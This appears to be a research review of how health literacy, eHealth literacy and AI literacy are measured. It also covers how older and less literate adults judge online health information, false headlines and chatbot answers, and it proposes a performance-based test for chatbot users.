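The age gap in health literacy almost disappears on word-reading tests, which measure medical vocabulary. In pooled results from studies that included people aged 50 and over, older people had 4.2 times the odds of limited health literacy on tests of comprehension, reasoning and numeracy, but only 1.19 times the odds on vocabulary tests. If 20% of younger people had limited health literacy, these ratios would imply rates among older people of about 51% and 23%, respectively.

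Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities, such as working memory, reasoning and speed, from crystallised ones, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Fluid abilities tend to decline with age much more than crystallised ones. Reading "antibiotics" aloud draws on a word learned decades ago, while working out the carbohydrates takes reasoning and working memory.

In *Is the Cloze Procedure Appropriate to Evaluate Health Literacy in Older Individuals?*, Ownby, Acevedo and colleagues (2014) compared how 69 people aged 65 and over and 167 younger people did on each of the TOFHLA's 50 gaps. Eleven gaps were harder for older people than for younger people with the same total score. Older people who were better at repeating digits in reverse order, a test of working memory, did better on these 11 gaps. Among the younger people, this ability made no clear difference.

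With education, verbal ability and reading skill held equal, the older group scored two to three points lower across all 50 gaps. Without the 11 gaps that older people find hardest, the difference shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Removing those gaps was bound to shrink the difference, so the link with working memory is more informative, though it comes from a small sample.

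Comparing people of different ages at a single time cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of schooling, as the OECD warned about its own survey. Kobayashi, Wardle and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Cognitive Function and Health Literacy Decline in a Cohort of Aging English Adults* by testing the same 5,256 people twice, six years apart. All were at least 52 at the start and had no cognitive impairment. They read a made-up medicine label and answered four questions about it.

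Scores fell by at least one point for 15% of the people who were 52 to 54 at the start and for 38% of those who were 80 or over. Some of these declines are probably due to chance, because a single mistake lowers the score by a point and 18% of the whole sample improved. But the share who improved did not vary with age, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why more of the oldest people declined.

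After adjusting for sex, ethnicity, education and occupation, the odds of a decline were 3.21 times as high in the oldest group as in the youngest. Adjusting for initial memory and executive function (measured by verbal fluency and visual search speed) reduced this figure to 2.26, and also adjusting for how much these abilities had declined reduced it to 1.65. For people aged 75 to 79, the same adjustments reduced the figure from 1.94 to 1.09, or almost no difference. Cognition therefore accounts for most of the effect of age on this test. The true decline may be larger, because people with limited health literacy were more likely to drop out of the study.

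Education and occupation were associated with decline independently of cognition. After these adjustments, the odds of a decline were 1.43 times as high for people who had done routine jobs as for former managers and professionals.

### What the scores predict

Low scores are a good predictor of misunderstanding medicine labels. In 2006, Terry Davis and colleagues showed US patients a bottle labelled "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". Of those with low REALM scores, 71% could repeat the instruction correctly, but only 35% could count out the right number of tablets for a day.

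Scores also predict hospital use and death, though less strongly. David Baker and colleagues reported in 2002 that older Americans with inadequate S-TOFHLA scores were 1.29 times as likely to be admitted to hospital as those with adequate scores. *Health literacy, cognitive abilities, and mortality among elderly persons* (2008) followed 3,260 people aged 65 and over for about six years. The death rate was 1.5 times as high in the low-scoring group before the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability. Scores are only weakly linked to taking medicines as prescribed, and some reviewers have found no consistent link.

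It is unclear how much of this predictive power comes from health literacy itself. The LitCog study tested 882 Chicago patients aged 55 to 74 on health literacy, cognitive ability and everyday tasks such as organising their pills and recalling spoken instructions. Patients with low health literacy did much worse on the tasks, but cognitive ability accounted for about 70% of the difference. *Low health literacy predicts decline in physical function among older adults* (Smith, O'Conor and colleagues, 2015) followed 529 LitCog participants and found that low scores on the Newest Vital Sign predicted later physical decline.

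Researchers in Scotland studied people born in 1936 and reported in *Role of cognitive ability* that scores on the Newest Vital Sign and the S-TOFHLA no longer predicted death once they adjusted for fluid ability in old age. Adjusting for childhood ability did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the tests may largely measure present cognitive ability. This hardly matters to a doctor who only wants to know which patients will struggle with a label. But if low scorers trust a chatbot too much, it is hard for a researcher to tell from the scores whether the cause is poor memory, poor reading or a lack of medical knowledge.

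### From a test score to a chatbot's answer

| Instrument | Length | Skill or self-rating | Any question about judging a source or claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 2–3 minutes | Skill | No |
| TOFHLA | Up to 22 minutes | Skill | No |
| S-TOFHLA | Up to 12 minutes | Skill | No |
| Newest Vital Sign | 2–3 minutes | Skill | No |
| Screening questions | 1, 3 or 4 questions | Self-rating | No |
| HLS-EU and HLS19 | 47 questions, or 16 or 12 in short forms | Self-rating | Yes, such as whether health information in the media is reliable |
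| Health Literacy Questionnaire | 44 items | Self-rating | Yes, a five-item scale |

None of the skill tests in the table requires people to judge whether a source or claim is sound. The questionnaires that cover this skill record only how good people think they are at it. The same is true of eHEALS, a questionnaire about online health information (reproduced in Wang and Luan, 2022, *Research progress on digital health literacy of older adults*).

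*Health Literacy among Non-Familial Caregivers of Older Adults* lists "evaluation skills" among the things the Newest Vital Sign measures, but this is open to dispute. One question comes close. It asks people to imagine that they have several allergies, including one to peanuts, and to say whether the ice cream described on a label is safe for them. It isn't, because it contains peanut oil. This is a judgement about safety, but people make it by trusting the label. *Disparities in registration and use of an online patient portal* notes that the label contains everything needed to answer all six questions. A chatbot's answer may leave out information the user needs to make a similar judgement.

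The TOFHLA is even less like the task of spotting a false answer. Readers can do well on it by filling each gap in a passage with the word that reads most naturally, and the completed passage is always true. A chatbot's false sentences also read naturally, so a reader who judged them the same way would accept them. A retired accountant could score 100 on the TOFHLA and still follow a chatbot's wrong advice to take two tablets at night, despite understanding every word of it.

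Self-ratings can mislead in a different way. Ruth, the imaginary user who accepted 95% of both right and wrong answers, might well say it is "very easy" to judge health information, because she seldom doubts it. Someone who has learned how often health claims are wrong might call this difficult and get a lower score.

A person can also do badly on a reading test and be sensibly cautious. A 35-year-old man who reads with difficulty might get only one question right on a test about an ice-cream label, yet usually call the clinic before giving his son any medicine. *Low Health Literacy and Evaluation of Online Health Information* (Diviani, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies of health websites and found that people with low health literacy or weak related skills tended to judge the information less well, but also to trust it less.

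A low score is still some reason to expect poorer discrimination, because people with less schooling or slower reasoning may also know less medicine or find it harder to spot a contradiction. This inference is indirect, and nothing in the tests would reveal a person's acceptance bias.

Health literacy tests are better at predicting who will misunderstand a correct answer. In the 2006 experiment, about two-thirds of low scorers could not count out the right dose from the instruction to take two tablets twice a day. If a chatbot correctly gave a patient that instruction, and he accepted it but took only two tablets a day, a researcher who recorded only whether he accepted the advice would count this as appropriate reliance.

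## Digital and AI literacy, claimed and demonstrated

Reading tests miss much of what people do on a phone, such as finding information, working the program and deciding whom to believe. Other measures cover these skills, but nearly all of them rely on people rating themselves.

### Eight statements about the Internet

*eHealth Literacy* (Norman and Skinner, 2006) defined eHealth literacy as the ability to find, understand and judge health information from electronic sources, and to use it to deal with a health problem. Norman and Skinner pictured this ability as a lily with six petals, each a kind of literacy. Three apply to any subject: basic reading and arithmetic, searching for information, and thinking critically about the media. The other three concern computers, science and health.

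One of their examples involves three websites about preventing smoking, one of which belongs to the cigarette maker Philip Morris. A teenager with good media literacy would ask why a tobacco company was giving this advice. If a chatbot blended the three sites into one paragraph, she would not see that a tobacco company owned one of them unless the reply included links and she followed them.

*eHealth Literacy 3.0* (Milanti, Norman and colleagues, 2025) makes reading, writing and speaking the stalk of its lily model, meaning that all other literacies depend on them. This may be too strict for the 35-year-old man who reads with difficulty, since he can speak his question and have the answer read aloud.

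Norman and Skinner also published a questionnaire in *eHEALS* (2006). People rate their agreement with each of eight statements from 1 to 5, for a total between 8 and 40. Most of the statements are about finding and using health information. Two are about judgement, including "I can tell high-quality from low-quality health resources on the Internet". The last is "I feel confident in using information from the Internet to make health decisions".

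Norman and Skinner intended eHEALS to measure perceived skill, but other researchers often use it as though it measured skill itself. *Measuring eHealth Literacy in the European Economic Area* (Weist, Nitsche and colleagues, 2026) found 132 European papers from 2020 to 2025 that measured eHealth literacy. All used self-ratings, and 94 used eHEALS. In an earlier worldwide review, *Performance-Based Measurement of eHealth Literacy* (Crocker, Feng and Duncan, 2023), 280 of 313 articles relied on self-ratings alone. Most findings about people with "low eHealth literacy" are therefore about people who rate their own skills as low.

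### The Digital Health Literacy Instrument

In *Development of the Digital Health Literacy Instrument*, Van der Vaart and Drossaert (2017) tried to improve on eHEALS by making the self-rating questions more specific and adding test questions. In the 21 self-rating questions, people report, for example, how difficult they find it to decide whether someone wrote a page to sell them something, or how often they lose track of where they are on a website. There are seven test questions, one for each skill the instrument covers. A typical one shows a screenshot and offers four possible answers and "I don't know".

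The 200 Dutch adults who tried the instrument rated themselves lowest at judging reliability, with an average of 2.70 out of 4. Yet 94.5% got the test question on that skill right. The question asked only where on a website to check the source, and van der Vaart and Drossaert suspect it was too easy. A person can know where to look for the source and still believe whatever is there. Answers to the seven test questions were also too weakly related to combine into a single score.

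The developers dropped the test questions from the 2026 version, which they tried out on 2,728 residents of the Dutch province of Friesland. Van der Vaart, Tuitert and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the Updated Digital Health Literacy Instrument*, explain that these questions were too complex to administer, added little and depended on each person's device and browser. The new version has 24 self-ratings but no measure designed for AI, which the developers leave to further research. People still rate themselves lowest on judging reliability.

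Xie and Mo (2023), in *Comparison of eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) and Digital Health Literacy Instrument (DHLI)*, gave both questionnaires to 277 Chinese Internet users aged 55 and over, 60% of whom were under 60. They used only the self-ratings from the DHLI. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with other traits.

| | eHEALS | Digital Health Literacy Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.02 | −0.22 |
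| Education | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Household income | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Functional health literacy (self-rated) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Xie and Mo conclude that the Dutch instrument is more valid, because real skill should correlate with schooling and basic reading. That is reasonable, but nobody in the study had to demonstrate any skill. People who left school early may also rate tasks as difficult because they have come to believe they are bad at them.

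Xie and Mo also interviewed 15 participants. A 59-year-old trader with a middle-school education said he had trouble telling the eHEALS statements apart, so he would "just roughly choose an option". He averaged 3.9 out of 5, above the sample's average of 3.5. A 71-year-old woman with a primary education could hardly answer either questionnaire without help. Literacy questionnaires can therefore be too hard to read for the people they are meant to identify.

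### Self-ratings against performance

*Does the eHealth Literacy Scale (eHEALS) Measure What it Intends to Measure?* (van der Vaart, van Deursen and colleagues, 2011) tested 88 Dutch adults with an average age of 43. Participants filled in eHEALS and then did nine assignments on a computer, from saving a file to making a decision based on several sources. They completed 73% of the basic operating tasks, 50% of those that involved finding information and 35% of those that involved using it to make a decision. The correlation between eHEALS scores and the number of completed tasks was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. For the information-finding tasks, it was 0.05.

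Neter and Brainin (2017), in *Perceived and Performed eHealth Literacy*, ran a similar test with older people. They visited 82 Israelis aged 50 and over, with an average age of 67, and gave them 15 tasks on a laptop, which took each person about an hour and a half. Participants' success rates were 83% for finding information, 73% for understanding it, 63% for appraising it and 57% for applying it. Their eHEALS scores correlated with their overall performance at 0.34.

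The difference between the two studies could easily be due to chance because both had few participants, although the Israeli result is more favorable to eHEALS. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.03 to 0.38 for the Dutch correlation and from 0.13 to 0.52 for the Israeli one. Both results are also in line with an analysis of 55 studies of many different abilities, cited by Crocker and colleagues, in which the average correlation between self-rated and tested ability was 0.29.

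A correlation of 0.34 is of limited use for telling people apart. Assuming that both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a researcher who picked two of the Israeli participants at random and guessed that the one with the higher eHEALS score was more skilled would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For appraisal alone, the correlation between claimed and demonstrated skill was 0.24, which lowers the figure to 58%. People's ratings of how well they could find information predicted their appraisal performance better, with a correlation of 0.49. This could be an accident of a small sample, but it is a reason not to use the two eHEALS statements about judgement as a measure of judgement.

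The less successful half of the Israelis averaged 72 years old, compared with 62 for the more successful half, and had used the Internet for fewer years. Some of the age gap may come from participants using a laptop that wasn't their own. The less successful half needed more than twice as much help with the computer, but about the same amount with the health content. A chatbot takes less navigating than a set of websites, so some of these people might do better with one. But they would still have to judge its answer while seeing fewer sources.

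The lower-scoring half also rated themselves lower, averaging 2.67 out of 5 against 3.39 for the other half, so many had some idea of their limits. This conflicts with research that Crocker and colleagues cite, in which the least proficient searchers were often highly confident. Neter and Brainin suggest that older adults may judge their own performance relatively accurately. But their participants were volunteers, and 72% had studied beyond high school, so the results provide little evidence about older people who read poorly.

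### When confidence passes for skill

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether skilled users are less likely to trust wrong answers from a chatbot, and measures skill with eHEALS. Suppose also that they really are, with a correlation of −0.3 between skill and trust in wrong answers. If eHEALS is related to trust only through skill, and its correlation with skill is 0.34, the researcher should expect to find:

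0.34 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.10

A study would need about 750 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. A study of 100 people would probably miss it, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that skill makes no difference.

Confidence can even reverse the result. Someone who feels sure of their ability to judge health information may accept an answer more readily because it seems right to them. Suppose that the part of the eHEALS score that has nothing to do with skill has a correlation of 0.2 with trust. That part has a weight of 0.94 (the square root of 1 − 0.34²), so the researcher should now expect:

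0.34 × (−0.3) + 0.94 × 0.2 ≈ +0.09

eHEALS measures how skilled people think they are at using online health information. If confidence makes people trust chatbots more, a researcher using the scale could report that people with higher eHealth literacy trust wrong answers slightly more, even if actual skill makes people trust them less. Confidence could also reduce trust. A woman who is sure of her own judgement may dismiss a chatbot that contradicts her, and eHEALS would then make skill look more protective than it is.

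Some literacy questionnaires also include items about trust. Wang and Luan list a 19-item eHealth literacy scale that researchers have used with older adults. Several items are about checking who owns a website or whether other sources agree, but the last four are about believing and trusting health information on the Internet. A researcher who compared the total score with trust in AI would therefore partly be comparing two measures of trust. The last eHEALS statement has the same problem to a lesser degree, as does any single question about people's confidence with health information.

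eHEALS is still useful to a researcher who wants to measure confidence. Combined with a performance test, it could show whether people who rate themselves above their tested skill accept more wrong answers than equally skilled people who don't.

### AI literacy scales

AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use their output. Here too, researchers often ask people to rate themselves. On the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale, people rate 12 statements about awareness, use, evaluation and ethics from 1 to 7. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* quotes one about being able to judge an AI product's capabilities and limitations after using it for a while. A man who has only asked a chatbot about minor symptoms that went away by themselves might strongly agree, even if its advice was poor.

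The Meta AI Literacy Scale, which Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) examine in *Meta AI literacy scale*, is also a self-assessment. It covers both AI literacy and psychological competencies that help people use AI. *The Six-Facet Artificial Intelligence Literacy Questionnaire (SFAILQ)* has 32 items, five of which concern emotional experience of AI. If liking AI raises a person's total score, a link between that score and trust is hard to interpret.

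A knowledge-based test has right answers, so confidence alone earns no points. A hypothetical example is "A chatbot's reply names an article in a medical journal. Can you be sure that the article exists?" Such a test would separate people who know that chatbots can make up references from people who only feel well informed. But someone can answer correctly and still fail to notice a false statement about their own pills.

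There is little evidence on older people. The developers of the six-facet questionnaire tested it on 2,443 Chinese participants aged 12 to 60, with a disproportionate share between 18 and 40. They compared the scores with confidence and engagement in academic work, which have little relevance to retired people. The 12-statement scale has been used with students, teachers and nurses, according to *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses*, and these groups all read for work or study.

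It is unclear whether anyone has validated an AI literacy scale with people who read poorly, and the Chinese interviews give reason to expect problems. Three of the 12 statements in the nurses' version are also reverse-scored, so people have to disagree with them to get a high score. A poor reader who misses a "not" would lose points for misreading the statement, regardless of how much they know about AI.

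### A test with real answers

Crocker and colleagues found 29 performance tests for the web, only two of which had appeared in more than one study. In one of the tests, 323 people aged 35 to 90 searched online for answers to six health questions, with up to 15 minutes for each, and the oldest group did worse than the younger ones. Because a chatbot does much of that searching itself, a test for chatbot users should concentrate on what they do with the answer.

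Such a test could show people 24 real chatbot answers to common health questions, half of which doctors had judged wrong beforehand. Some of the wrong answers should offer false reassurance and others raise a false alarm, so that always choosing the cautious option would not earn a perfect score. For each answer, participants would say whether they would accept it and how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. Researchers could then calculate discrimination and acceptance bias separately.

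The confidence ratings would distinguish people who make the same mistakes. Suppose Ines and Karl each accept six of the 12 wrong answers, but Ines is 95% sure of each and Karl is 55% sure. Ines sees no reason to ring anyone, while Karl has doubts and might ring a pharmacist if he had the number to hand.

Participants should be able to hear the answers as well as read them. They should also say what they would do, such as how many tablets they would take and when. Otherwise a researcher could mistake poor reading for poor judgement. Printed or recorded answers would avoid the dependence on devices and browsers that troubled the Dutch developers. A separate exercise would have to cover how people word their own questions.

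Twenty-four answers may be too many for someone who reads slowly or tires easily. Neter and Brainin propose a shorter test in which a computer chooses each task based on how the person did on the last one. This test would need a large stock of answers of known difficulty, and researchers would have to replace them as chatbots changed. They would also have to tell participants at the end which answers were wrong, so that nobody left believing them.

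## How older and less literate readers judge health information online

Before chatbots, most people who looked up health questions online used a search engine and chose from a list of websites. Researchers have been studying how people judge those websites since at least 2001, but few have tested participants' health literacy, and much of the best evidence on age comes from experiments with political news.

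### Low literacy and health websites

Diviani and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that people with weaker skills judge health information less well but also trust it less. This finding rests mainly on years of schooling, because most of the studies compared people by education and only four measured health literacy itself. None of the studies was an experiment, and their samples ranged from 8 to 8,586 participants.

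The strongest evidence on judgement comes from a 2004 study by Eric Benotsch and colleagues. They gave people with HIV in Atlanta the TOFHLA, a reading test built from hospital materials, and asked them to rate two web pages for accuracy, trustworthiness and three other qualities. One page came from JAMA, a leading medical journal, and the other promoted an unfounded cure for AIDS. People with lower TOFHLA scores rated the cure page higher and the JAMA page lower than people with higher scores did. This suggests they were worse at telling reliable information from unreliable information, because readers who were simply more trusting would have rated both pages higher.

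Education showed a slightly different pattern. In Benotsch's study and a later one of 419 people with HIV, those with less schooling rated the cure page higher than others did but rated the JAMA page about the same. They could have been both worse at telling good pages from bad and somewhat readier to believe what they read. Both studies used only one good page and one bad one, so quirks of those pages may have affected the results. Of the ten studies in the review that looked at people's ability to judge health information, seven relied on self-ratings, which predict tested skill poorly.

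The evidence on trust is less direct. Only one study compared trust with scores on a health literacy test, the Newest Vital Sign, and it found no link. Of 17 studies that compared trust with education, ten found that less educated people trusted online health information less, two found the opposite, four found no difference, and one found a difference only among people with schizophrenia. One of the ten, *Socioeconomic Status and Health Communication Inequalities in Japan*, was a national survey. It found that the odds of trusting websites were about one-third lower among people with a high-school education or less than among better-educated people.

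Almost all of these surveys asked a single question about online health information in general. A person can distrust the Internet and still believe the page in front of them. Markus Feufel and Frederica Stahl saw this when they watched 22 German speakers search for health information. One group was under 30, better educated and experienced with the web, and the other was 50 or over and less skilled. Both groups said they doubted the quality of health information online, but their doubts disappeared once they opened a site. The less skilled group had mainly doubted their own ability to find their way around. So a low trust score in a survey is weak evidence that someone would reject a wrong answer.

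Diviani and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about the criteria people use to judge online health information. In focus groups, 43 American parents with low health literacy judged sites by their position in the search results, the quality of their pictures, celebrity endorsements and who had written them. The parents generally trusted university researchers, but almost none trusted the government as a source. The focus groups included no parents with high health literacy, who might judge sites the same way. A survey in Australia and New Zealand found that less educated people were less likely than more educated people to check a health site's credentials.

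### Eight people and a search engine

Birru, Monaco and colleagues (2004), in *Internet Usage by Low-Literacy Adults Seeking Health Information*, recorded what eight adults in a Pittsburgh reading programme did on screen. The adults read at a third- to eighth-grade level. Their average age was 41.5, and five rarely or never used the Internet. After a short computer course, they used Google to look up a health topic of their choice, the three main treatments for lung cancer, and what the diabetes drug metformin does. The researchers then opened a page on the American Cancer Society's website and asked them to find two ways to help prevent bowel cancer.

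The participants got 3 of 16 answers right when they had to find a website themselves, and 5 of 8 in the last task, when the researchers chose the cancer society's website for them. The cancer society's answer was also easier to read, at an eighth-grade level compared with an average of about eleventh grade for the health sites participants found. Finding a suitable page was therefore a large part of the difficulty, along with reading it. Even when participants found the right answer by searching, most read it aloud from the screen and could not put it in their own words.

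Seven of the eight people clicked on advertisements, and five used them to answer questions. Half of those looking for lung cancer treatments ended up on the same site, which sold a dietary supplement as a cancer cure. The advertisements had practical advantages, so gullibility may not explain these choices. They stood out in coloured boxes and had little text. When someone mistyped "lung cancer" as "lung caner", the advertisements still matched the topic, but most of the ordinary results did not.

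Afterwards, seven of the eight said it was very easy to find trustworthy information on the Internet. Birru and colleagues suggest that some may not have realised how badly they had done, while others may have been embarrassed about their reading or wanted to please researchers from the local hospital system. One participant remarked that the Internet has its "shysters", like anything else. Eight people are too few to show how common any of this is, and Google's results page has changed a lot since. The recordings are still useful because, unlike a survey, they show where each search went wrong.

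### Whom people with low health literacy trust

Chen, Hay and colleagues (2018), in *Health Literacy and Use and Trust in Health Information*, asked 600 American adults how much they trusted 25 sources of health information, from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a great deal"). They also gave participants the Newest Vital Sign, a health literacy test scored from 0 to 6. After adjusting for education, income, age and other traits, they found that people with lower scores put more trust in television, social media, blogs and celebrity pages, friends, and drug companies, and less in specialist doctors and dentists. Scores had no clear link with trust in the other 18 sources.

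The differences are small. Each additional point on the test was associated with 0.06 more trust in specialists and 0.09 less trust in social media. From these figures and the sample's averages, someone who scored 1 would be expected to rate specialists at about 3.2 and social media at about 2.1, while someone who scored 6 would rate them at about 3.5 and 1.6. Both would trust specialists far more, but the gap is 1.1 points for the low scorer and 1.9 for the high scorer. If specialists are much more reliable than social media, low scorers have poorer resolution, meaning that their trust reflects differences in reliability less closely. Their trust is not uniformly higher or lower.

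People with lower scores were also more likely to use social media and blogs for health information and less likely to use medical websites. Chen and colleagues tested 25 sources for use and 25 for trust, so one or two of the links they found could be due to chance.

Later surveys partly agree. In *eHealth Literacy and Trust in Health Information Sources*, people with higher eHealth literacy trusted specialised health sites more and social media less, much like Chen's high scorers. But in *Relation of corona-specific health literacy to use of and trust in information*, a survey from German-speaking Switzerland, people with higher health literacy about COVID-19 trusted every kind of source more. *Trust in and Use of COVID-19 Information Sources Differs by Health Literacy* found that American students with lower self-reported health literacy trusted family members less for COVID-19 information.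 Chen and colleagues had found that people with lower health literacy trusted friends more and family about as much as others did. The surveys measured health literacy in different ways and some took place during a pandemic, so it is hard to tell which of these differences are real.

Unlike these surveys, *Making decisions about health information on social media* asked people to judge particular claims, in two experiments that tracked their mouse movements as they chose an answer. Health literacy affected how readily people accepted misinformation. People with adequate health literacy settled on an answer sooner, and were more confident about simple statements.

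### Older people and health websites

Older people tend to be wary of health information online. In the Japanese survey, they were less likely than younger people to trust websites, as well as books and magazines. *Trust in the Internet as a Health Resource Among Older Adults* surveyed Americans aged 50 and over and found that those who trusted the Internet were more likely to say it had helped them look after their health. Distrust may have kept the others from useful information, but people who had already found good information online would also have had more reason to trust it.

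In a 2024 poll of 3,379 Americans aged 50 and over, described in the University of Michigan's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*, 20% had little or no confidence that they could spot false health information. The share was higher among people who rated their memory or health as fair or poor. *Age Variation Among US Adults’ Social Media Experiences and Beliefs* found that social media users aged 50 to 74 were more likely than younger ones to agree strongly that health falsehoods are hard to detect. Older users may be less skilled at detecting them, or they may have a better sense of how hard it is.

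Participants in the Michigan poll trusted some kinds of website more than others. Among those who had used a commercial health site such as WebMD, 36% found it very trustworthy, compared with 59% of those who had used a hospital or health system's site and about 60% for government, charity and university sites. Commercial sites were nevertheless the most used, at 39%, while only 11% had used a university's or medical school's site.

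Older and younger patients also seem to judge websites in similar ways. *How users make judgements about the quality of online health information* compared how often patients of different ages used various criteria and found few differences. But the patients described their own habits and may not have noticed everything that influenced them.

*Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, a University of Utah study, recorded the browsing of more than 1,000 American adults for four weeks. Only 13% visited a low-credibility health site, and such visits made up 3% of all health-related browsing. A tenth of the participants accounted for more than three-quarters of the visits. Low-credibility sites made up a larger share of older people's health browsing, so their greater exposure was not only a result of spending more time looking up health questions.

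Few of these visits to low-credibility sites began with a Google search or a Facebook post. People mostly came from other such sites or went there directly, and those who already believed false health claims were more likely to visit. The visitors seem to be a small group, most of them older, returning to sites they favour, rather than people who stumble on bad advice and fail to recognise it. The browsing records therefore don't show that the average 70-year-old is easily misled.

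### True and false headlines

Experiments with news headlines test judgement more directly. Participants read a mix of true headlines and ones that fact-checkers have found to be false, and say which they believe. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, combined the original data from 31 such experiments in the United States, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements. They used signal detection theory to measure discrimination (how well participants told true headlines from false ones) separately from acceptance bias (their general tendency to believe headlines, true or false).

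Participants judged 68.5% of the true headlines and 67.2% of the false ones correctly. Pooled across participants, this gives a d' of about 0.9, half that of Omar, the imaginary chatbot user. Older participants were better than younger participants at telling true headlines from false ones. They were also more inclined to call a headline false, which made them particularly good at rejecting false headlines but also led them to reject some true ones. The older group ranged in age from 48 to 88, according to heise online's *Meta-analysis*.

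Education had no credible effect on discrimination, although more educated people were slightly more inclined to answer "true". That seems to conflict with the finding that less educated people gave the AIDS-cure page higher ratings. One possible reason is that judging the page took some medical knowledge, and education may help more with that than with judging news. Another is that people who volunteer to judge dozens of headlines probably read fairly well, so the experiments may have included few people with literacy problems like those of Birru's participants.

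In other experiments, older people detected false news about as well as younger people, if not better. Pehlivanoglu et al. (2023) had young and older adults read news articles early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some about the virus and some about everyday subjects. The two groups detected false articles about equally well. Among the older adults, only the "oldest old" were more susceptible, according to an account of the experiment from the Social Science Research Council.

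There is less evidence on health claims. In *Age differences in susceptibility to stroke-related health misinformation on social media*, Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) had 320 Chinese participants judge statements about strokes. They found no overall difference in how readily the age groups accepted a statement, but nearly all of the older group were between 41 and 50, so the result is weak evidence about people of 75.

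### Why older people share more falsehoods

Older people share more false news than younger people, even though they may be at least as good at spotting false headlines. During the 2016 US presidential election, Facebook users over 65 shared almost seven times as much false news as adults under 30, according to CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025).

Part of the explanation is that people do not see a balanced set of headlines at home. Suppose a man believes half of the false headlines that favour his own party and a tenth of those that favour the other. In an experiment with equal numbers of each, he would believe 30% of the false headlines. If 90% of the false headlines in his Facebook feed favour his party, he would believe 46% of them, although his judgement has not changed.

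Older people seem to favour their own political side more than younger people do. Guilherme Ramos and Leaf Van Boven, whose research CU Boulder describes, showed political headlines to about 2,400 people in the United States and Brazil. People aged 55 and over were more partisan and readier to believe and share headlines that suited their party, whether or not they were true. The researchers found no evidence that older people were worse at analytical thinking or at telling true news from false.

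Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024), in *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news*, had survey answers and browsing records from the same samples of Americans. Older people visited more dubious news sites than younger people, yet they were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones and rated the false ones as less accurate. Differences between samples could not explain this mismatch. Older people did give higher accuracy ratings to "hyperpartisan" headlines, which are heavily slanted but not strictly false. Such headlines are common on many dubious websites, but most headline experiments leave them out.

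Strong partisanship can also make people look more discerning than they are, since someone who rejects a false headline because it favors the other party still gets the answer right. In *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information*, notes on a June 2026 talk by Lyons, Bruns (2026) reports that this may explain the apparent skill of older Republicans. Partisanship could also explain some of the advantage that Sultan and colleagues found, although their analysis accounted for whether each headline suited the participant's politics.

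Party loyalty probably matters less for health information. Lyons, who also led the study of visits to health sites, told the University of Utah that age has a much bigger effect for politics, because people enjoy political content more and don't feel part of a team when they share a false health claim. People can still favour a particular view of their own illness. A man who has long suspected that his cholesterol tablets make him tired may be too quick to believe a page that supports his suspicion.

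### Familiarity, memory and prior knowledge

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why age might make people easier to mislead. One is that people tend to mistake familiarity for truth, because a claim they have come across before is easier to take in. Sultan and colleagues found that participants were more likely to call a headline true if they said it was familiar. This is weak evidence on its own, since people may say a headline is familiar because they believe it. But experiments with trivia statements have found that repetition makes a claim more believable months later, even for people who know enough to reject it.

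It is less clear that familiarity misleads older people more than others. *One Dose Is Not Enough*, an article about correcting COVID-19 misinformation, lists memory decline as a reason to expect this. Yet the older participants in the headline experiments leaned towards answering "false", whereas frequently mistaking a vague sense of familiarity for truth would be expected to make them lean towards "true".

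Another proposed mechanism is weaker memory for where a claim came from. In Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026), Lyons says that memory for particular events may decline with age. Suppose a 76-year-old woman reads in an advertisement that a herbal tea can replace blood pressure tablets, and dismisses the claim. Two weeks later she remembers the claim but not the advertisement, and wonders whether her pharmacist mentioned it. Headline experiments could easily miss this problem, because participants judge each headline as soon as they have read it, before they have had time to forget the source.

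Older people also rely more on what they already know, which saves mental effort. Lyons compared people's ability to spot false news with their cognitive reflection, the ability to override an answer that feels right but is wrong. More reflective younger people rejected much more false news, but reflection made much less difference among older people. The older participants may have recognised, without reasoning it out, that a headline did not fit what they knew. Sultan also suggests, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation*, that political knowledge and general experience explain older people's advantage.

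Prior knowledge helps only if it is correct. In 21 of the 30 cases where the less skilled searchers in Feufel and Stahl's study trusted a website, they did so because it confirmed what they already thought. This was true in only 4 of 28 cases among the younger, more skilled group, who usually trusted a site because it contained what they were looking for. Two of the poor readers in Pittsburgh described things that were not on the page. One said a page about lung cancer was about giving up smoking, presumably because he knew the two were connected.

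Personal experience can mislead people in a similar way. In the Chinese experiment on strokes, participants in their twenties who had a personal or family history of stroke were more willing to accept statements about strokes, including false ones, and were no better at telling true from false. Participants in their forties did not show this effect. *The Effect of Age on Electronic Health Literacy* found that older students judged health information by their own experience and prior knowledge, but also by its source, its date and whether a professional had written it.

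These studies offer little support for the idea that older people are simply more trusting, and the headline experiments and surveys of trust in websites suggest the opposite. Older people may still be vulnerable to skilled persuasion. *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation* showed false health messages to people aged 51 to 76, most of them well educated, and found their persuasive techniques quite effective, even though participants were probably more alert than usual. The study had no younger group for comparison.

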